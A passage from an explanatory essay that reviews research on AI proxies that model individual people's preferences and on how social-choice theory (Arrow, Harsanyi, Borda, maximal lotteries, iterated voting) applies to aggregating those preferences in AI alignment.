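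The model was less reliable about strengths of preference. When it answered directly, the amount of income its answers implied giving up for a longer life or an easier job was within 50 per cent of the human figure. When it reasoned first, the amount was off by 50 to 150 per cent, even though reasoning had made the model better at predicting choices.

People's choices depended slightly on which story came first, which is a bias rather than a preference about how to live. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its order effect was about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned, the effect was 1.7 times as large as people's and in the same direction. The model had learned much of what people value but still had this kind of bias. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether language models recover preferences or reproduce biases that look like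 preferences. They suggest testing models on decisions where researchers know the best choice and know that people often miss it.

### Telling whether this person is biased

Knowing which biases people have in general doesn't tell an AI whether a particular person has one. Suppose a woman's usual café makes good coffee half the time. She recognises every good cup but mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good, so 70 per cent of the coffee seems good to her:

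$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

She will behave exactly like a customer with accurate taste whose café makes good coffee 70 per cent of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees only such people's choices, and not the quality of what they get, can't identify which of them is biased any better than by guessing.

They also found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which someone dismisses bad results more readily the more confident she already is. The observer arranges a long run of bad cups. A customer without the bias learns from them and goes elsewhere, while one who is biased and confident enough at the start keeps coming back. With enough bad cups, the observer can tell from her next choice which kind of customer she is, with as small a chance of error as desired.

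An AI might gain information this way that it could not get from reading or watching. But someone has to specify the form of the bias beforehand, and the same test can fail for the woman who mistakes a fixed share of bad cups for good ones. Most people would also object to an assistant that deliberately spoiled their coffee to find out how they think.

### Models of particular people

Martin's plan needs a proxy agent for each person, so knowing what most people prefer doesn't help a consultant who disagrees with them. GPT-5.4's predictions barely improved when Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it information about each respondent's age, family and attitudes to money, work and risk.

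Other researchers give the model much more information by putting a long record of someone's answers into its instructions, then asking it to answer new questions as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games, then repeated these tests two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the twins run on Claude Opus 5.5.

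The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answer to each question they tested and removed questions that overlapped too much with the rest of the material.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
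| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because a twin can hardly match someone's answers more often than that person matches their own. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this ceiling, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. By that measure, the best of these twins scores about 92 per cent. (The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent comes from an earlier version of the study.) But giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent without any knowledge of the individual.

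The interview does seem to provide such knowledge. Twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with a generic model given no information about the person than with the person. Twins given the most information agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic model 64 per cent. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a student who never mentions a job probably has no supervisor.

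### Two large tests that disagree

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used twins based on Twin-2K-500, a public collection of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. When the collection was first tested, the twins matched people's answers with about 72 per cent accuracy, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

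They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to its person's, so a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 gets 0.83. The full twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, which isn't significantly worse, and a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

The extra information did help the twins tell people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins get the order right, but both kinds of twins are off by one point for each person.

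Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on most survey questions, while a score based on distance rewards safe answers near the middle of the scale. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, though Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. I suspect the choice of questions matters most. Park's twins answered questions about politics, religion and family using interviews and surveys on much the same subjects. Peng's twins had to respond to studies that had little connection to the information they had about the person, as a proxy in a hospital often would.

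Two papers give reasons for caution about the better result. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the interview-based evidence covers questionnaires and short tasks, but not long interactions or changes over time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) finds that models predicting personality from people's writing can have a low average error even when their predictions are close to what they would guess for anyone. Because an average can hide errors for people with unusually high or low traits, the study examines those people separately.

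### Who gets a worse proxy

In tests by Peng and colleagues, twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious habits were far from the middle. Equal voting rights would be worth less to someone whose proxy often misrepresents them.

Park and colleagues found that fuller information reduced most of these gaps. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic facts to 2.7 with the interview and surveys. The consistency of people's own answers differed by 3.5 points between the same groups, which may largely explain the remaining gap. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in their own consistency. However, the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

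Average accuracy can also hide errors that all go in the same direction and so don't cancel out when many proxies vote. For example, Peng's twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare.

### Predicting, acting and endorsing

Most of this evidence concerns predicting what people say. A proxy also has to act for someone on questions she has never faced, and the results there are worse. In five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, people's choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90. The twins' choices were no closer to a person's than the sample average would have been. Twins given interviews and surveys had a lower correlation with people's choices (0.45 to 0.50) than twins given only demographic facts (0.56). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews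 may reveal how people see themselves but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

Telling the proxy what its person cares about may not be enough either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models sets of priorities to act on, then inferred the priorities from their choices. The models kept the broad priorities distinct more reliably than they reproduced the exact weights. A proxy for the hospital consultant might be told that she cares more about how sick a patient is than about waiting time. To choose between a slightly sicker patient and one who has waited far longer, it also needs to reflect how much more she cares about sickness.

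For ambitious value learning, the proxy would have to predict what a person would endorse on reflection. None of these studies measures that, because they compare twins with the answers people actually gave. If someone shows the same bias both times they answer, a twin that reproduces the bias scores higher than one that corrects it.

Peng and colleagues count it as a distortion that their twins were too rational. For example, the twins didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better one more popular. Martin would want a proxy to be free of such errors, but the twins weren't consistently free of them. One such error is the default effect, the tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment and not at all in a newly designed one. The difference probably arose because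 the model was trained on descriptions of the classic experiment, rather than from any assessment of whether the bias was acceptable in each case.

Researchers could begin to test endorsement by picking questions on which a person's answer differs from her twin's. They would show her the twin's answer and the reasons for it, give her a few weeks to think, and see whether she changed her mind. They would also need a second group, in which the twin generates arguments for a randomly chosen answer, to measure how often people change their minds just because the machine is persuasive.

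## The moral assumptions inside every way of combining preferences

Even if every proxy represented its person perfectly, the hospital's AI would still have to turn all their preferences into one rule for allocating beds. Martin's third premise is that this step needs normative assumptions of its own. Three people are enough to show why:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | sickest first | most likely to benefit | waiting time |
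| Surgeon | most likely to benefit | waiting time | sickest first |
| Patient | waiting time | sickest first | most likely to benefit |

The nurse and the patient prefer "sickest first" to "most likely to benefit". The nurse and the surgeon prefer "most likely to benefit" to "waiting time". But the surgeon and the patient prefer "waiting time" to "sickest first". The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

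Holding the votes one after another only hides the problem, because the result then depends on their order. If the chair starts with "sickest first" against "most likely to benefit" and puts the winner against "waiting time", then "waiting time" wins. If the chair starts with "most likely to benefit" against "waiting time", the final winner is "sickest first".

With three options and many voters who rank them at random, a cycle like this appears about 9 per cent of the time. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Kaizhao Liu and others that, in a random model of preferences, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast. People's opinions aren't random, so cycles are probably rarer in practice.

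### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

The Marquis de Condorcet published the voting cycle in 1785, and for a long time afterwards people studied voting rules one at a time. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that a good method might have to meet and asked which methods meet them. Suppose a finite group of at least two people ranks at least three options. Arrow proved that no method of turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

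| Condition | What it requires | How people escape by dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings | Assume that preferences have a simple shape |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Accept cycles, or choose by lottery |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | Hardly anyone drops this on purpose |
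| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences the group always follows | Let the hospital's director decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks those two | Use a points system such as the Borda count |

Arrow himself called the conditions "value judgments", and a designer who drops one is making a value judgement too.

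Assuming that preferences have a simple shape works for some questions. If the hospital is choosing how many hours a day visitors may stay, everyone probably has a favourite number and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats or ties every other number in a majority vote. Rules for allocating beds don't lie on a line like this, and neither do most of the outcomes that ambitious value learning has to score.

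Ambitious value learning can't give up the group ranking either, because any utility function ranks all outcomes. That leaves independence as the condition usually given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition, which the Borda count meets, that lets the group's ranking of *x* and *y* also depend on how many options each voter places between them.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance and accepts every possible ranking. If at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator, who always gets her favourite of the possible winners, or in some situation a voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

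Designers can accept strategic voting, as Martin does, or prevent it. They can prevent it by allowing only two options, or by choosing the middle voter's favourite when preferences are single-peaked. They can also use random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and follows it, so nobody gains by lying about her favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a key example of a method that doesn't reward lying, and compares such methods using people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems.

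### Adding up strengths of preference

The methods Arrow considered use only people's rankings of the options. An AI that has learned each person's utility function also knows how strongly she prefers one option to another, but Amartya Sen showed that this doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless there is some way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

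John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 comes closer to what ambitious value learning needs. It is about gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on, and it assumes that:

- each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms;
- the group's preferences satisfy them too;
- if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference:

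$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n + c$$

If the group must also prefer an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, the weights can all be positive.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. The group's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes gives each person the average of her utilities for those outcomes, and it must also give the group the average of the group's two utilities. Only weighted sums of the individual utilities, with or without an added constant, preserve averages.

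An AI that maximises the expected value of one function automatically satisfies the axioms. If it is also indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, it is adding up people's utilities with some set of weights, even if nobody chose those weights.

But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Since everyone's scale is as arbitrary as Bob's, "give everyone equal weight" means nothing until someone decides how large each person's unit is.

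Suppose three patients share a ward that can either stay quiet at night (A) or admit visitors (B). Two value A at 1 and B at 0. The third, whose husband works late, values B at 5 and A at 0.

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 1 | A |
| Sum of utilities | 2 | 5 | B |
| Sum after rescaling each person to run from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | A |

Observing more of these patients' choices would not show which method is right. The majority vote ignores how strong each preference is. The plain sum assumes that a unit is worth the same on all three scales, although B stays ahead as long as one of the third patient's units is worth more than 0.4 of another patient's unit. Rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally for everybody, so a patient who would be slightly annoyed counts as much as one who would be miserable.

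Rescaling also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the managers add building work on the ward at night (C). It is worth −4 to each of the first two patients and 0 to the third, who would sleep through it. After rescaling, the first two patients give A 1, B 0.8 and C 0, while the third patient's numbers don't change. A still totals 2, but B now totals 2.6 and wins.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that a group should obey the axioms. Suppose two equally sick patients need the same bed. If they have equal weights and equal amounts to gain, giving the bed to one of them produces the same expected weighted sum as tossing a coin, but many people would say that the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the outcomes should include how the hospital made its choice, and that people can assign utility to that. I think the reply works,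 but it makes elicitation harder, because the AI has to learn what people think about procedures as well as results.

### Choices that come before any vote

Anyone applying these theorems must first answer Baum's questions about whose views to include and how to measure them. Developers of language models answer these questions whenever they hire people to compare responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if these people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model doesn't reflect society's preferences.

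In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that seeing the information makes 80 per cent of users worse off by 1 unit each and the rest better off by 20 units each. The average gain is 3.2 units per user. But four out of five users prefer an answer without the information, so the chatbot learns in training to leave it out.

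A developer could prevent this by asking only the students who might qualify, or by asking everyone how much the information matters to them. The first remedy changes whose preferences count and the second changes what the developer measures, but neither requires a new voting rule.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on making models reflect a variety of views. It distinguishes three goals: presenting a range of views, adopting a view that someone specifies, and matching how common each view is in a population. It finds that existing work often confuses the choice between these goals with the question of whose preferences the model should reflect. A model that perfectly matches the spread of opinion among its paid judges could still misrepresent its users.

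Measuring preferences also includes deciding which of a person's preferences should count. People have preferences about one another's lives, and Sen showed that these can make two modest principles conflict. In Stanford's version, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

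If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so respecting that preference too creates another cycle. An AI could avoid the cycle by ignoring what each man wants the other to read, but it would then overrule a preference they share.

Whoever writes the list of options has power as well. The building work changed the winner on the ward without being a serious candidate.

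### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who fit one score to many people's comparisons are already using a voting rule. Define the Borda count of an answer $y$ as its average win rate against other answers:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $y'$ is an answer picked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, training ranks the answers by their Borda counts.

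Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. At the optimum, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by real average win rate.

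Suppose five people compare two answers, A and B, and three prefer A. Training gives A the higher score. Then someone adds C, a clumsier rewording of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A is still the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Training can violate Arrow's independence condition in this way.

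Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Some would welcome this in a hospital, where a rule everyone can accept may be better than one that 60 per cent love. Critics reply that the Borda count rewards blandness. In the example, though, B wins only because a worse copy of it is among the options, which is hard to defend on either view.

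Small technical decisions can change the voting rule. Before training, many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers because they regard the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so this step would change the winner from B to A.

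### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so copies are a practical concern. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer hardly changes any scores. They prove that the standard method isn't robust in this sense.

Their alternative gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would get alone. They proved that this version is robust if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. It wouldn't necessarily help in the example above, where everyone agrees that the rewording is worse.

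*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* also tests both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions of romance the highest average score on the original data, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores both times. The test was artificial, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

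The weighted method also needs a measure of how close two answers are, and whoever chooses that measure decides which differences matter. For example, "the patient should get the bed" and "the patient should not get the bed" are nearly identical under a measure that compares only wording.

### When training overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes that each answer has its own score. Real systems calculate every score with one formula, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 that if the formula is linear, the trained system can score one answer higher when everybody prefers the other, which violates even the weak Pareto condition.

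Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that this can happen even with one judge. Suppose the formula adds up points for warmth and accuracy, and the judge cares twice as much about accuracy. Answer A is much warmer than B. Answer C is very slightly colder and very slightly more accurate than B, so she prefers C. If the total weight on the two features is limited, training puts nearly all of it on warmth, because the large gap between A and the others affects the fit most. The formula then ranks B above C. With several judges, their disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way.

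A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are suitably limited. They could guarantee the Pareto condition for linear formulas only in an idealised case where comparisons cover every direction evenly and all differences are equally large. Even then, training can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking. The proofs don't establish how often these failures happen.

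### What comparisons cost without strengths

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, even with two judges, two answers and unlimited data, no training method can always recover the judges' average scores, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this matters. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility that anyone could have achieved, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people pick the better of two answers with a reliability of $\beta$, as in the usual model of preference training. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion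 below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is 5, this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose one person in five values answer A at 1 and all the other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A. The majority only slightly prefers the other answers, so it still picks A about 38 per cent of the time. Every comparison therefore comes out close to fifty-fifty overall, and you can't tell from the data that A has an average utility of 0.20 while each of the others has only 0.08.

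Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring each answer. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. In the hospital's cycle, this lottery would give each of the three rules a one-third chance.

Ordinary preference training does worse, and its distortion at $\beta$ = 5 could be up to about 6.4. Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of ordinary training can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. The scores may be accurate for the answers that people compared most often, but the limit can force the model to choose between two answers that people rarely compared with each other. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the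 same limit.

All of this assumes that utilities are comparable between people, which was the difficulty with Harsanyi's weights. The model also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so someone who cares deeply but wavers because the question is confusing would look nearly indifferent.

More information about each person helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify which types of people are in the population. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly she feels.

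It may also be possible to give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that does this and matches the best possible distortion bound for every group on a list the designers provide, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are modest, which suggests that everyday disagreements may cause much less distortion than the worst cases. But somebody has to choose the groups, and the hospital can't apply different admission rules to two patients who need the same bed.

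### Fair shares

Even a method with the lowest possible distortion can ignore the preferences of nearly half the population. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that ordinary preference training and Nash learning both always give the first answer if there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. If two people in a hundred switched to the second answer, both methods would always give that one instead.

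Random dictatorship would give one answer 51 per cent of the time and the other 49 per cent. But with three or more answers, it requires people's favourites, which can't always be worked out from pooled comparisons. If half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the comparisons, and choose a mixture that guarantees each group at least some share.

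Another approach is to keep several rankings instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent a large set of rankings with a small set. For example, if 30 per cent of people put an option in their top two, about 30 per cent of the chosen rankings should too. The paper proves that this is always possible for positions in the ranking, but that some other proportionality guarantees are impossible.

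### Seven meanings of "robust"

Martin wanted a robust aggregation method, and these results use at least seven different standards of robustness. The table compares three rules under ideal conditions, with accurate data, a separate score for each answer and no limit on how much training can change the model.

| What "robust" can mean | Borda count (ordinary training) | Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Random dictatorship |
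|---|---|---|---|
| Respects unanimous preferences | yes | yes | yes |
| Picks the Condorcet winner if there is one | no | yes | no |
| Isn't affected by near-copies | no | exact copies only | yes |
| Has the lowest possible distortion | no | yes | no |
| Gives groups shares that match their size | no | no | yes |
| Gives nobody a reason to submit a false ranking | no | no | yes |
| Changes only slightly if a few people change their minds | no | no | yes |

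Random dictatorship does well in this table but can waste a lot of utility. If one person in a hundred values an option at 1 and everyone else is almost indifferent, random dictatorship picks that option only 1 per cent of the time.

No rule could meet all seven standards, because two of them conflict. When 51 per cent of people are on one side and 49 per cent on the other, picking the Condorcet winner means choosing the larger side's answer every time, while proportional shares require choosing the smaller side's answer about half the time. The designers have to decide which standard matters more, so Martin's third premise holds.

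The decision also depends on what the AI is for. If a hospital drew a ballot every morning, it would follow each group's favourite rule on a share of days roughly proportional to the group's size. If an AI drew one ballot and permanently maximised that person's utility function, everyone else would have had a chance of being drawn but no say afterwards.

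## Repeated voting by agents that represent people

Martin's fourth premise is that a richer voting process reduces the number of normative assumptions needed to combine people's preferences. This would be true if the proxies' rounds of strategic voting led to the same acceptable winner regardless of the voting rule, the starting ballots and the order in which the proxies changed their votes.

### How a repeated vote settles

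Most research uses plurality voting, in which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. In iterated plurality voting, the voters usually start by naming their favourites. Then one voter at a time may change her vote after seeing the totals. The process ends at an equilibrium, where no voter could get a result she prefers by changing only her own vote.

Suppose seven proxies choose an admission rule for the hospital. Three vote for "sickest first", three for "most likely to benefit" and one for a lottery, and ties go to "sickest first". The seventh proxy's person prefers "most likely to benefit" to "sickest first", so the proxy switches its vote from the lottery to "most likely to benefit", which wins 4 to 3. None of the three losing proxies can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium.

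An equilibrium can still be a terrible outcome. If all seven proxies vote for a rule that everybody hates, that rule still wins by 6 to 1 after any one proxy switches, so no proxy has a reason to change its vote. The starting ballots therefore matter, and researchers often assume that voters start by voting honestly for this reason.

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010), in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, proved that iterated plurality voting always reaches an equilibrium under certain conditions. Voters move one at a time, all votes count equally, and a fixed order breaks ties. Each change must also be a direct reply, meaning that the voter switches to an option that wins as a result. Meir (2017), in *Iterative Voting*, gives a short proof for voters who start honestly and always pick the best direct reply. It goes roughly like this:

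1. Call an option a contender if it is winning or if one more vote would make it win.
2. A voter who moves takes her vote from a losing option and gives it to one that then wins. The winning total never falls, and no other option gains a vote, so an option that has dropped out of contention can't return.
3. Everyone starts with her favourite. When a voter moves, she picks the contender she likes best apart from any she is leaving. Since no new contenders appear, her next move has to be to something she likes less.
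4. With *m* options, she can step down her own ranking at most *m* − 1 times. With *n* voters, there are at most *n*(*m* − 1) changes altogether.

For 300 proxies and four admission rules, that is at most 900 changes, which a computer could get through in no time.

The conditions matter, though. Suppose two people who never change their minds vote for the lottery, and two proxies strongly dislike it. One proxy votes for "sickest first" and has "most likely to benefit" as its second choice, while the other has the reverse order. If ties go against the lottery, either proxy could defeat it by switching to the other's first choice. But if both switch in the same round, they swap votes, and they can keep doing this for ever.

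Meir and colleagues also found that three voters whose votes have different weights can keep changing their votes in an endless loop. Martin compared the proxies to liquid democracy, where a popular delegate may cast hundreds of votes, and the theorem wouldn't cover such delegates. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016), Meir, Polukarov and colleagues show that breaking ties by lot also removes the guarantee, although some sequence of moves still leads to an equilibrium from any starting point.

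Changing the voting rule usually removes the guarantee that voting will settle. Veto voting, in which each person votes against one option, still settles under similar conditions. But Meir lists examples of endless loops for the Borda count, for ballots on which everyone approves a fixed number of options (two or more), and for other common rules. Loops are rare in simulations, so this may not matter much in practice. Still, a designer who insists on a guarantee has to use one of the crudest rules available, whether or not it is fair.

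### Proxies that learn how to vote

Martin's proxies don't calculate direct replies but learn by trial and error, like the agents in the simulations behind this part of the plan.

*Learning agents for iterative voting* (Airiau, Grandi and Perotto, 2017) models each voter as an agent facing a multi-armed bandit problem. The agent's options are the ballots it could cast, and the reward for each depends on who wins the election. The agent sees only the winner of the previous round. It keeps a running estimate of each ballot's reward and usually casts the ballot with the highest estimate.

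*Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* (Grandi, 2022) reports the main result, for nine voters and seven candidates. The researchers generated 7,331 sets of somewhat correlated preferences, each with a Condorcet winner. After about 300 rounds, the agents elected that winner in roughly 85 per cent of cases, which was better than the standard forms of repeated voting and many one-round rules. *Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?* (Grandi, 2024) reports that the agents had matched the Borda count after 50 to 100 rounds.

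This is impressive for agents that know so little. Asking the hospital's staff to vote 300 times would be impractical, but proxies could do it in seconds. However, the agents all vote at once, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will settle. In about 15 per cent of cases, they also passed over an option that a majority preferred to each alternative.

Liekah, in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting* (2019), a thesis supervised by Grandi, gave similar agents several yes-or-no questions at once. One of its examples shows why they might need more than one round. In hospital terms, three voters decide whether to open each of three clinics. Each voter wants a different pair, and all of them think that opening all three would be the worst possible outcome, perhaps because the hospital couldn't staff them:

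| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's favourite | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2's favourite | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3's favourite | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Three questions have eight possible outcomes, so Liekah scores each outcome from 7 for a voter's favourite down to 0 for her least favourite. Opening all three clinics scores 0 for everyone. Opening only clinics 1 and 3 scores 6, 7 and 5, an average of 6. If the voters see the first result and try other ballots, they may reach an outcome like this one.

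Liekah ran simulations with 3 to 15 agents and up to six questions, or up to 64 possible ballots. Each setting had 500 games of a planned 2,000 rounds each. The agents often learned to reach results with higher average scores, but how well they did depended on how Liekah turned a ranking into rewards.

One version used the scores themselves as rewards, so each step down the ranking lowered the reward by 1. In the other, the favourite outcome had a reward of ½, the next ¼, then ⅛, and so on. Both versions describe the same rankings. With the equal steps, even 15 agents voting on six questions kept improving if they experimented at random 10 per cent of the time. With the halving rewards, three agents voting on three questions did well, but 15 agents voting on four questions made no important progress. Far down the ranking, the halving rewards are so close to zero that an agent can barely tell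 a mediocre outcome from a very bad one.

The comparison slightly favours the agents rewarded in equal steps, because Liekah measured success by the same scores they were earning. This advantage doesn't explain why some groups with halving rewards hardly improved.

The other learning method Liekah tested is sensitive even to the units. It adds a bonus for ballots the agent has rarely tried:

$$\text{score of a ballot} = \text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

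Here $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $N$ is how often the agent has cast that ballot. Suppose that after 100 rounds an agent has cast one ballot 60 times, for an average reward of 5, and another 4 times, for an average of 4. The bonuses are about 0.28 and 1.07, so the first ballot leads by 5.28 to 5.07. Halving all of the person's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it puts the second ballot ahead by 3.07 to 2.78, so her agent votes differently. An arbitrary scale like Bob's can therefore affect a vote even when nobody adds up utilities.

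More sophisticated learners don't necessarily serve the group better. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained neural networks to vote in one-off committee elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Each network could approve any number of candidates. When the networks had no information about one another's preferences, they learned to approve only their few favourites. This behaviour was stable, and all the elected committees met the study's standards of proportional fairness.

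But the networks typically learned to approve too few candidates for the good of the group, so Bürgermeister and colleagues tried requiring each voter to approve a minimum number of candidates, equal to 40 per cent of the seats (four for a committee of ten). Over 576 experiments, this rule raised total welfare in about half the cases and lowered it in 3 per cent.

Some proxies may also learn better than others. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 70,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to gain an advantage over honest voters in a single election. Networks with limited information could often do so under the Borda count, but instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular options, was much harder to exploit. If some people in the hospital have more capable proxies, the voting rule will partly determine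 how much extra influence those people get.

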